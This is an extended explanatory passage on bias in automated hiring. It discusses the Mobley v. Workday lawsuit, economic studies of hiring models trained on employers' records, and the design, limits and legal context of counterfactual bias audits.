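Workday denies that its tools discriminate. At a hearing, its lawyers described the Assessment Connector as only a bridge to other companies' AI products, but offered no evidence for this. A second feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills named in a job advert with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If that description is complete, the feature doesn't need data on whom the employer hired before, so it has no obvious way to reproduce past prejudice. It could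 still disadvantage a group in other ways, for instance if its members describe the same skills in different words. Workday also told Fortune (2025) that its tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. This is a weaker defence, because the tools could still rely on proxies for those traits.

The court has so far decided which claims may proceed and who may join them. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, but rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. On 16 May 2025 she gave preliminary approval to a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, who must choose to join it. The standard for approval at that stage was close to plausibility. She left for later the questions of how the recommendation system works and whether any disparity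 comes from Workday's algorithms or from employers' preferences.

The 2026 rulings followed the same pattern. On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. On 6 July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). None of these rulings decided whether the allegations were true. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a claim, the court considers whether the plaintiff would have a case if every allegation were true (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley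 v. Workday*).

The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 to turn the suit into a class action. They argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the class on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The company argued that two different companies had built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that for most of the 15,000 there was no evidence that any of these features had scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of early December 2026, no court has made a finding about how any of Workday's tools were trained.

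Workday argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is close to a useful test, because a harmful tool should produce different results at the two sets of employers. But the comparison cannot show much difference for people who fail almost everywhere, because their success rate has hardly any room to fall. A better comparison would use all applicants and check whether the gap in selection rates between groups of applicants widened when an employer turned a feature on.

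The plaintiffs may never get the data for that. On 29 May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias tests because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) adds that Workday does not have to hand over its customers' applicant records either, because its contracts make the records the customers' property. The data the plaintiffs did obtain doesn't include age, and Workday says their expert therefore did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

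### What case reports can establish

The St George's case alone proves that decision labels can carry past bias into a program. The school built a program to match its own selectors' decisions, and it penalised women and people with foreign names for years. Amazon's tool is evidence that models can pick up signs of sex without being programmed to, but it doesn't show what those models were predicting. Mobley's complaint is so far evidence only of what the plaintiffs believe.

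Cases like these can't show how common the problem is, however many there are. Collier happened to pass an open door, Amazon's former insiders talked to a reporter, and Mobley was persistent enough to sue. Most rejected applicants never learn that software scored them, so many biased tools have probably escaped notice, while fair tools don't make the news. The cases may also overrepresent one kind of error. If bias reversal led a model to overrate women, the women who benefited would have no reason to complain, and the men who lost out would have trouble finding out why.

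Even a verdict against Workday might not reveal what its models learned. To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity and prove that a particular practice caused it, but they do not have to explain why the software behaved that way. A jury could conclude that a feature harmed older applicants without anyone establishing whether the cause was the existing staff, recruiters' past choices or something else.

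## Evidence from employers' own records

News reports and lawsuits rarely include the data needed to check what a model learned from an employer's files. Economists have obtained such data from two large companies and tested models on real applicants. At one company, an ordinary model would have selected fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews as the recruiters did. At the other, a model trained on a less trustworthy label identified good candidates whom recruiters had rejected, including women and members of racial minorities.

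### A Fortune 500 company's analysts

The final version of *Hiring as Exploration* (Li and colleagues, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2026) uses 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. About 58% of the applicants were Asian, 29% white, 9% Black and 4% Hispanic, and a third were women. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without meeting them. Teams of employees interviewed the rest and voted on whom to hire.

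Li and colleagues trained their models to predict whether an interviewed applicant would receive and accept an offer. They used only the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, so applicants whom recruiters had screened out didn't count as negative examples. The models used 106 features, including race and sex. Given one interviewee whom the company hired and one whom it didn't, the ordinary supervised model ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues then had this model choose from the 39,947 people who applied from 2018 onwards, selecting as many each month as the recruiters had interviewed.

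### Giving credit for uncertainty

Li and colleagues compared this model with one that also gives weight to what the employer could learn from an interview. Computer scientists call the underlying problem a contextual bandit. Someone must choose repeatedly, seeing results only for the options they choose, and must balance exploitation (taking the option that looks best now) against exploration (trying others to learn about them).

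Suppose a firm has interviewed 1,000 people and recorded only whether each one studied theatre. It hired 30% of the 900 who didn't and 20% of the 100 who did. Anna, an economist, and Bea, a theatre graduate, now apply, and the firm can interview only one of them. A supervised model picks Anna because the firm hired a higher percentage of people who hadn't studied theatre.

The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

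score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B is larger for people unlike those in the training data. If n is the number of past interviewees and s the share who studied theatre, B is √((1 − s)/(ns)) for a theatre graduate and √(s/(n(1 − s))) for anyone else. B is 0.095 for Bea and 0.011 for Anna. Bea's score is 0.20 + 2(0.095) = 0.39 and Anna's is 0.30 + 2(0.011) = 0.32, so Bea gets the interview.

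The bonus shrinks as the firm interviews more theatre graduates. After 300 more interviews, Bea's bonus would be only 0.08. If the firm had still hired 20% of all the theatre graduates it interviewed, her score would be 0.28 and Anna would win with 0.34. If the rate had risen to 35%, Bea would score 0.43 and the evidence would justify giving her the place.

With 106 features, the bonus becomes B = √((x − x̄)′V⁻¹(x − x̄)), where x is the applicant's features, x̄ is their averages, and V is a matrix of how much the features vary, separately and together, in the training data. Race has no special role in this formula, so a white applicant with an unusual career also gets a bonus.

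### What the two models would have done

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share the company would hire after interview | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

The recruiters interviewed about 4.1% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 5.9% of everyone else. The supervised model would have interviewed 1.8% and 6.3%, a ratio of 0.29, far below the four-fifths that US regulators look for. The exploring model would have interviewed 10.6% and 5.0%, so it fails the same rule of thumb, but with everyone else selected at the lower rate.

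Li and colleagues could calculate the shares by race and sex directly, because the company recorded both for nearly every applicant. They had to estimate the hiring rates because of selective labels, and did so in three ways.

The researchers first looked only at people the company had interviewed. They built another model to imitate the recruiters' preferences, and compared the interviewees it ranked in the top half with those the supervised model ranked there. The company had hired 17% of the interviewees whom only the supervised model put in the top half, compared with 7% of those whom only the recruiter model did. But this comparison excludes applicants whom recruiters rejected before the interview, and recruiters might be good at screening out hopeless ones.

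The second method, which produced the 32% and 27%, reweights the interviewees to represent all the applicants a model would pick. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 people with a certain profile, each of those interviewees counts 20 times. This works only if recruiters didn't act on relevant information missing from the data. Recruiters did see a little information that the data lacked, such as the name of an applicant's college, when the data included only the college's rank and region.

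The third method tests that assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. Applicants picked by the strictest recruiters did no better at interview than those picked by lenient ones, although they should have done better if recruiters had been using unrecorded information well.

Li and colleagues also used this variation to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The company hired an estimated 8.5% of those whose scores from the supervised model were above the median and 5.6% of those below. That gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Black or Hispanic applicants made up 4% of the high scorers and 14% of the low scorers, a gap of almost four standard errors. The evidence that the supervised model disfavours these groups is therefore stronger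 than the evidence that it would triple the hiring rate.

### Why the supervised model cut minority shares

One possible cause is too little past data. Li and colleagues balanced the training data so that half of the roughly 500 to 600 people in it were hires. Black and Hispanic people made up under 5% of hires over the whole period. If that was also true in 2016 and 2017, the model had at most about 15 Black and Hispanic hires to learn from.

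A shortage of examples doesn't by itself lower a group's scores, though. The supervised model applies no penalty for uncertainty, and its fitting procedure tends to drop features with weak evidence behind them. The shortage could still harm able Black and Hispanic applicants indirectly if their credentials differed from those of the mostly white and Asian hires. They might then get middling scores, which are too low when only one applicant in 18 gets an interview.

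The label probably explains more. Black and Hispanic people were 13% of applicants, 9.4% of interviewees and under 5% of hires, so after an interview the company hired them at roughly half the average rate or less. If their share of interviews was the same throughout, they had about 460 interviews, and the company hired fewer than 30 of them. At the average rate it would have hired about 50, and chance would rarely cause such a large shortfall.

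Women were about a third of applicants, interviewees and hires, and the supervised model raised their share. Because most hires were men, a model that rewarded resemblance to the workforce should have lowered it. At this company, the model's treatment of each group followed that group's success at interview, not its share of the staff.

Li and colleagues trained a second pair of models to predict offers alone, to separate the company's decisions from applicants' refusals. The supervised version cut the Black and Hispanic share further, to under 2%. If these applicants had a low hiring rate because they refused offers, removing refusals from the label should have raised their share.

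That leaves the company's decisions after the interview, which its records can't explain. Interviewers may have been prejudiced, Black and Hispanic candidates may have done worse on the exercises, or recruiters may have overlooked the strongest Black and Hispanic candidates. Li and colleagues favour a version of the last explanation, in which recruiters sought diversity but chose weaker candidates over stronger ones from the same group. They acknowledge that they had no objective measure of quality and that managers' decisions may themselves be biased. They had performance ratings for only 180 of the hires in their sample, about 23 of whom got the top rating.

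Bias reversal was also unlikely to help. As Rambachan and Roth showed, it requires decision-makers to base their choices on information that isn't recorded, and the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters showed no sign of that.

### Hiding race, or setting a quota

Li and colleagues also hid race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model. The Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it selected fell from 24% to 14%, still above the share among recruiters' selections. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%. When the model had data on race, Asian applicants got small bonuses because they were very common in the pool. With race hidden, their less common degrees and careers earned them larger bonuses. The estimated hiring rate fell slightly.

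Li and colleagues then tried a quota that made the supervised model match the applicant pool's racial makeup within each batch of 100 applicants. The estimated hiring rate fell from 32% to about 10%. They blame the quota's rigidity, since it requires about one Black or Hispanic interviewee per batch, whether the batch contains several strong Black or Hispanic applicants or none. That can't be the whole explanation, because matching the pool changes only roughly one pick in eight. Even if the company had hired none of the replacements, the rate should have fallen only to about 28%, assuming the people they displaced were typical picks. Choosing within such small batches may have worsened the picks from every group.

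### A randomised trial with software engineers

Li and colleagues had to reconstruct what their models would have done, but *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment in which a model overruled recruiters in randomly chosen cases. The employer was a multinational conglomerate hiring software engineers in one location. Its developers had trained the model on four years of applications, several hundred thousand in all, using the words on each résumé as well as education and work history. They labeled applicants 1 if they had received an offer and 0 otherwise, even if recruiters had rejected them before the interview. In theory, this filled-in-zeros label leads a model to copy recruiters' prejudice.

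Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 applicants and flagged about 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. The company automatically gave a random half of these an interview. The other half went through the usual screening, along with everyone the model hadn't flagged. Interviewers and applicants didn't know about the experiment.

Recruiters chose to interview about half of the flagged applicants without the model's help. The automatic interviews raised the share by 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining applicants had withdrawn. With 400 people in each half, that means about 120 extra interviews, all with people whom recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill puts these people's success rate, the extra offers divided by the extra interviews, at 37%, which implies only about 44 extra offers.

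According to Cowgill, they were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than the candidates whom the recruiters and the model both liked, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added or deleted per day. Cowgill also writes that the model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without a referral or previous experience.

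The figures behind that last claim matter most for bias, but the draft's sections on differences between groups and on the role of noise are headings with no text. Even a finished breakdown by race would rest on a few people, because there were only about 44 extra offers. The selected publications on Cowgill's CV (2026) do not include the paper.

### How a model could improve on its teachers

Cowgill attributes the result to recruiters' inconsistency, which can let a model learn that the candidates they disfavour do well. The inconsistency can also come from differences between recruiters. If a company assigns applications to recruiters at random, some disfavoured candidates will reach a more sympathetic one.

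Under this theory, the model would still understate the disfavoured group's advantage unless recruiters had picked completely at random. Inconsistent recruiters also can't correct for prejudiced interviewers. Suppose one type of candidate deserves to pass 60% of interviews and another 40%, and recruiters choose between them by tossing a coin. If interviewers wrongly fail more than a third of the stronger type's candidates who deserve to pass, that type's recorded pass rate drops below 40%, and the model ranks the weaker type higher however much data it has. The low hiring rate after interviews at Li and colleagues' company could be an example of this, though nothing in the records confirms it.

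Cowgill also warns against judging a model by its weights. A model might deduct points for inexperience and still help inexperienced people if recruiters had penalised them more heavily. The weights alone show how the model treats applicants, but not who would gain or lose if it replaced the recruiters.

### Comparing the two studies

| | Li and colleagues (supervised model) | Cowgill |
|---|---|---|
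| Jobs | Analysts and data scientists | Software engineers |
| Label | Hired, among people interviewed | Offered a job, with zero for everyone else |
| Race and sex as features | Yes | Generally not |
| Test | Replay of past applications | Randomised trial |
| Model's power | Replaces the recruiters' choices | Adds interviews to them |
| Minority applicants | Share falls by more than half | Hiring rises, by an unstated amount |

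The results are the opposite of what one would expect from the labels alone. Li and colleagues kept recruiters' rejections out of their label, but their supervised model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Cowgill's model reportedly helped minorities, even though its label counted every rejection as a failure.

The experiment's design may be part of the answer. Cowgill's model could guarantee someone an interview but never take one away, so it could not reduce the number of people interviewed from any group. If the company had replaced the recruiters with the model, applicants whom only the recruiters would have picked would have lost their chance, and the experiment doesn't show who those people were. Li and colleagues gave their models a fixed number of interviews, so interviewing more people from one group meant interviewing fewer from another.

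The companies may also have been biased at different stages. If the conglomerate's recruiters undervalued minority applicants but its interviewers were fair, a model trained on offers could learn from the recruiters' inconsistencies. At the Fortune 500 company, the larger drop came after the interview, where such inconsistencies can't help the model. This is a guess, but a firm with complete records could start to check it by comparing the groups' selection rates at each stage.

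### When selections become training data

When an employer selects applicants, their outcomes become training data for later models. Li and colleagues included this feedback loop in their replay. After every 100 applicants, they added the outcomes of each model's picks to its training data and refitted the model. They could do this only for applicants the recruiters had interviewed. If the exploring model picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, the researchers could add only those five outcomes.

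In the real data, Li and colleagues saw no evidence that either model learned over 16 months. The exploring model's Black and Hispanic share didn't fall, which they take as a sign that these applicants' outcomes were good enough to justify selecting them. It could also mean that too few outcomes arrived to change the share. The model's 27% hiring rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because it would have been the same if the company had hired none of the model's Black and Hispanic picks and 36% of the others.

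The researchers also ran simulations with invented outcomes to observe the loop more clearly. In one, Black applicants' chance of being hired if selected rose steadily during 2018 until it reached 100 percent, while everyone else's stayed the same. The exploring model soon selected more Black applicants, and by the end it selected almost nobody else. The supervised model made this shift much more slowly because it had rarely selected Black applicants and so had little chance to learn that their prospects had improved. In simulations where minority applicants' prospects worsened instead, the exploring model selected far fewer of them once it had evidence of the decline.

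The simulations show that a supervised model can be slow to correct an outdated estimate. They don't show how slow it would be in practice, because they assume that a group of applicants goes from ordinary to perfect in a year, which no real group does.

Cowgill also points out that the loop makes hiring records less informative, because a model applies the same rule to everybody and removes the inconsistency that made the old records useful. The next model, trained on the first one's selections, will have few outcomes for the kinds of people the first one rejected.

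Keeping recruiters involved may not restore much of that variety. When Cowgill's recruiters judged flagged applicants without knowing the model's recommendation, they approved 60% of those who hadn't withdrawn. When they knew the model had recommended an interview, they approved 85%. Some of the increase may have been politeness, since these applicants were getting an interview anyway. But if recruiters defer to the model in ordinary use, and developers later train on their approvals, the new labels will partly reflect the old model's recommendations.

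Neither study followed a working model as its employer retrained it on the applicants it had selected, so both assume the size of the effect in real hiring. An employer could measure the effect by interviewing a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects. At the company Li and colleagues studied, 100 such interviews would have been about 4% of the interviews held in 16 months. That would be enough to reveal a large error in the model's predictions about rejected applicants as a whole, but probably not about any one minority group.

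## What a counterfactual audit measures and what it misses

A model can select fewer women than men because it responds to signs that an applicant is a woman, or because women's applications differ in ways it would penalise in anyone. An employer's records are rarely enough to tell these explanations apart. A counterfactual audit tests the first one directly by changing only the signs of an applicant's group, such as a name, and measuring how the decision or score changes.

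### From matched résumés to models

The best-known experiment of this kind tested people, not software. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They adapted real résumés from job websites, swapped schools and employers between the two cities to disguise them, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker group. For most adverts, they sent two résumés from each group, randomly giving one of the two a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh.

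The researchers chose first names that were far more common among one race in Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't recognise them as Black names, even though they were distinctively Black in the records.

Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger resume raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black names.

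Because the names were assigned at random, differences in the résumés can't explain the average gap. But no employer saw the same résumé under both names, so the experiment can't show how any particular employer would have treated Emily's résumé if it had carried Lakisha's name. Statisticians call this inability to observe both versions of the same case the fundamental problem of causal inference.

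An auditor can submit the same résumé to a model under two different names without the first submission influencing the second. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used 24,024 pairs of invented profiles to test whether language models would advance each candidate to a phone interview. They turned off the random element in the models' answers so that any difference within a pair would come from the name. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the name changed the answer in 1,396 pairs. The model advanced only the candidate with the white name in 953 of them and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 gives an average gap of 2.1% of all pairs, but the name changed the answer in 5.8% of pairs, almost three times as many.

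### The formula and its three choices

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, write the measure for sex as

gap = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))]

X is an application from a stated pool, and T edits it to produce a male-presenting version, T(X, m), and a female-presenting version, T(X, f). The model gives each version a score, h. The gap is E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))], the male version's score minus the female version's, averaged over the pool. Suppose three applicants score 72, 55 and 40 in their male versions and 70, 55 and 45 in their female versions. The differences are 2, 0 and −5, so the gap is −1, or one point in favour of women, even though the first applicant scores higher in the male version.

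The result depends on the pool of applications tested, because a model may respond to the applicant's sex in some kinds of application and ignore it in others. An audit that uses invented graduates provides little evidence about how the same model treats experienced nurses.

The result also depends on how the auditor edits the résumé. Isley and colleagues changed names, pronouns, titles, words such as "daughter" and "waitress", and single-sex organisations such as fraternities. They took each new name from a past applicant from the same country, so that the edit wouldn't also change the person's apparent nationality. An audit that swapped only names would have missed the penalty that Amazon's tool reportedly put on "women's chess club captain". A language model that makes the edits may also accidentally improve or weaken the résumé. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*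 (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by having the model write a résumé with no signs of identity, then add one sign at a time under instructions to leave the qualifications alone.

Finally, an auditor has to choose what to measure. A two-point drop in score may not affect an applicant far above the cut-off but may eliminate someone just over it. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, therefore also record changes in rank and whether applicants stay on the shortlist. In their demonstration with 100 base candidates and five jobs, changes in score and shortlisting stayed within their tolerances for every edit. Average change in rank and a measure of ranking quality each gave borderline warnings. One of the warnings was for the neutral baseline, which had no demographic signs added, so that warning can't be evidence of bias. Auditors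 who compute many measures need a baseline like this to estimate how often they will get false warnings.

### What a gap says about its cause

A gap too large to be due to chance shows that the score responds to the changed cues, but not where the model learned to respond to them. The invented firm with 800 male and 200 female applicants shows how little the audit reveals about the past. In case A the firm held both sexes to the same standard, and in case B it required five more points from women. Suppose the model in each case has applicants' sex as its only feature, and an auditor switches it.

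| Records and label | Male version | Female version | What the audit finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, resemblance to staff | 80% | 20% | Favours men |
| Case B, "hired" | 0.10 | 0.05 | Favours men |
| Case B, performance of those hired | 95 | 97.5 | Favours women |
| Case B, ratings that dock women 2.5 points | 95 | 95 | No gap |

A gap in favour of men appears both where the firm was fair and where it was prejudiced. In the third row, the firm discriminated against women, but bias reversal makes the model favour them. In the last row, the effects of prejudiced managers and prejudiced hiring cancel out, so the audit finds no gap. Investigators need the training records to tell whether the label was biased. Even with those records, a gap is uncertain evidence of bias in the label. Isley and colleagues show that unbiased labels can also produce a gap if the model lacks some job-relevant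 fact that differs between men and women.

The absence of a gap also doesn't show that the training labels were unbiased. If developers redact every cue that the auditor will change, the model receives the same text either way and is certain to pass. But Isley and colleagues found that a model could still infer sex from redacted applications to a master's programme. Given one application from a man and one from a woman, it would rate the man's as more likely to be from a man about 81% of the time. A scoring model can use the faint patterns that remain after redaction to reproduce a bias in its labels, and the audit won't detect it.

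### A clean audit beside a skewed result

Suppose a model selects everyone with an unbroken employment history, which 60% of the men and 30% of the women in a pool have. If an auditor changes every name and pronoun, the employment dates stay the same, so no decision changes. The measured gap is therefore zero, even though the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5.

That is well below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, which US agencies set out in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The rule concerns disparate impact, while the audit tests for disparate treatment. The model in the example has a disparate impact but shows no sign of disparate treatment.

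A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but the employer may still have a defence if unbroken employment predicts good work. A low ratio can also arise by chance when the numbers are small. If an employer selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more woman would have made it 1.

A model can also fail a counterfactual audit while selecting men and women at equal rates. Suppose it selects men who score at least 50 on a test and women who score at least 60. If the women in the pool score higher, half of each sex may be selected. The ratio of selection rates would then be 1, and an employer who checked only that ratio would miss the double standard. A counterfactual audit would expose it, because a woman who scored 55 would be selected under a man's name.

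Some auditors try to connect the two measurements. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calculates how much proxy features, rather than a name, change each person's score. On Adult, a standard set of US census records, the proxies raised the privileged sex's scores by 7.5 points on average and lowered the other sex's by 8. Selection rates were also lopsided, with a ratio of 0.078 between the sexes. A measure like this could flag the rule about unbroken employment if the auditor listed career breaks as a proxy for sex. But it would flag the rule whether or not the job required unbroken employment, so someone would still have to judge which proxies are legitimate qualifications.

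### Names carry more than race or sex

An employer who rejects Lakisha may be reacting to her apparent social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered this possibility because the names in their study did differ in class. In Massachusetts birth records, about 92% of the white babies with the chosen names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% of the Black girls and 67% of the Black boys.

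Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were judging class rather than race by comparing names within each race and sex. If employers were judging class, Kenya (70% of mothers had finished high school) should have got more callbacks than Latonya (31%), but Latonya got slightly more. In all four groups, names with better-educated mothers tended to do worse. This is decent but inconclusive evidence against the class explanation, because each group had only nine names and none of the four correlations was statistically significant. Employers might also assume that all Black applicants are poorer, without distinguishing Kenya from Latonya, and a comparison within a race can't detect that.

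Names also suggest age. Bertrand and Mullainathan's list came from people born between 1974 and 1979, who were in their twenties when the résumés were sent out and are about 50 now. Gao and colleagues drew partly on the same list for entry-level jobs in 2026. They gave both profiles in a pair the same age, which helps, but a name that suggests another generation may still make a profile look odd. If the Black and white names on the list have come to suggest different ages, some of the measured gap could be due to age.

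*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), a paper on surnames in language models, concludes that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute" and that auditors should limit their claims accordingly. Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly conceded that, strictly speaking, they had measured the effect of how Black a name sounds. Their results therefore tell us less about the many Black Americans whose names don't sound Black. An auditor of a model can reduce the problem with little extra work by using hundreds of names and repeating the test with other cues, such as pronouns or membership of a society. If the gap appears with every cue, class or age becomes a less likely explanation.

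### Differences the résumé doesn't show

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a statistical objection in 1993. Even if two groups have the same average ability, ability may vary more in one group than in the other, and that difference can create a gap without any prejudice.

Suppose an employer wants people whose ability is at least 70, whichever group they belong to. Applicants with a certain weak résumé average 60 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 10 in group A and 5 in group B, so about 16% of group A and 2% of group B reach 70. If callback rates match those percentages, an audit that uses weak résumés will find strong discrimination against group B. Applicants with a certain strong résumé average 80, with the same standard deviations, so about 84% of group A and 98% of group B reach 70. An audit that uses strong résumés will therefore find discrimination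 against group A. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, concluded that audits can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does.

*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2010) offered a remedy that requires résumés of varied quality. In the example, a better résumé raises group B's callback rate much more than group A's, which shows that group B varies less. Once the analyst allows for that, no gap remains. The correction assumes that a better résumé signals the same improvement in ability for both groups.

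The objection probably doesn't explain the callback gap in Boston and Chicago. Better résumés helped Black applicants less than white applicants, which on this logic suggests that employers thought Black applicants' abilities varied more. Employers called back only a small minority of applicants, which is consistent with a high bar, and a group that varies more should clear a high bar more often. Black applicants got fewer callbacks, so correcting for the difference in variation would widen the gap. However, the correction would be very imprecise, because the benefit of a better résumé for Black applicants was too small to distinguish from chance.

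Heckman also pointed out that audits measure discrimination at the average firm, whereas discrimination in the market depends on the firms where people end up working. If Black workers can avoid the worst employers, an audit that includes every employer overstates the discrimination they experience. This objection matters less when many employers use the same model to screen applicants, because applicants can't avoid the model by applying to another of those employers.

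Unequal variation affects an audit of a model differently, because the auditor observes the score itself. Any gap in scores is real, whatever the groups' abilities are. But a model that accurately predicts who reaches 70 would give group B lower scores on weak résumés and higher scores on strong ones. In a pool with equal numbers of weak and strong résumés, the two gaps cancel and the formula gives zero. Auditors should therefore report the gap separately for weak and strong applicants. The audit does not settle whether an accurate forecast based on group membership counts as discrimination, which is a legal and moral question.

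### Can sex change while all else stays fixed?

A counterfactual audit compares two versions of a person that differ only in race or sex. Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that such a pair can exist.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race, unlike freckles, can't be separated from a person's other traits. If history and social practice created racial categories, as most scholars believe, then a person's race affects what everything else about them means. In her clearest example, a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts. The two candidates differ in more than sex, because a skirt means something different on a man. If employers reject the man more often, whether they have discriminated depends on what it is fair to expect people to wear at work.

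Kohler-Hausmann still accepts audits as evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade because most people already agree that Black and white applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. Where people disagree about that, a counterfactual does little to settle whether a policy discriminates. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert calculated that a certain Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had a chance of more than 95% if treated as African American. She argues that one can accept these figures and still dispute that the policy was discriminatory.

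*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) directs the argument at the diagrams computer scientists use to represent cause and effect. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one causal link can be changed without changing the others. The standard example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of men and 35% of women got in. The gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The usual analysis treats sex as a cause of department choice, then tests whether sex has any further effect when the department is held fixed.

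Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in our society. They think asking for the effect of sex apart from such associations is like asking for the effect of being Catholic apart from the Pope and the resurrection. Being able to describe a Catholic who never goes to Mass doesn't separate Catholicism from the Mass. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly warns that counterfactual tests of fairness may require an incoherent theory of what race is.

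The rule about unbroken employment shows the argument's practical effect. An auditor who regards a career break as a fact about qualifications leaves it unchanged, and the model passes. Another auditor might regard interrupted careers as part of what it means to be a woman in the labour market, and edit the employment history too. If 60% of the male versions and 30% of the female versions then have unbroken employment, the audit finds a gap of 30 percentage points, even though the model and the applicant pool are the same in both audits.

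A common reply is that an audit changes an employer's perception of race, not race itself, which describes the name experiments well. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) answer that perceiving someone as Black can include forming beliefs about, for example, their income. A researcher who holds apparent income constant may then be removing part of the effect under study. The researcher may have good reasons to do so, but those reasons concern what counts as fair treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state and defend them.

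Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) defend the causal approach in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. Nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade, such as crimson, yet redness still causes the pecking. In the same way, they argue, race can be a cause even though changing it always means changing some of the more specific features that make it up. The researcher has to list those features, and critics can dispute the list because a different list can lead to a different conclusion.

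In the audit formula, the edit T serves as that list. This seems the right way to take the objection, at least for software. Auditors don't need a theory of sex to show that a program's score falls when certain words change, but they do need one to describe the result as "the effect of being a woman." They can avoid most of the difficulty by publishing exactly what they changed and, where people disagree about what belongs on the list, reporting results for both a narrow edit and a broad one.

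### What the law asks auditors to measure

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, an independent auditor divides the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law doesn't set a minimum result.

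Such an audit would report the ratio of 0.5 in the example of unbroken employment, which a name swap misses, but it would show no problem in the model with a double standard. It requires data on applicants' sex and race, whereas a counterfactual audit requires only access to the model. The city's rules don't require figures for age or disability, so an audit that follows them could provide no evidence on the claims of the older applicants suing Workday.

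Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. The others haven't necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for recruiting and evaluating candidates as high-risk, so they are subject to duties such as conformity assessments and continued monitoring. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties, and those for hiring systems now apply from 2 December 2027.

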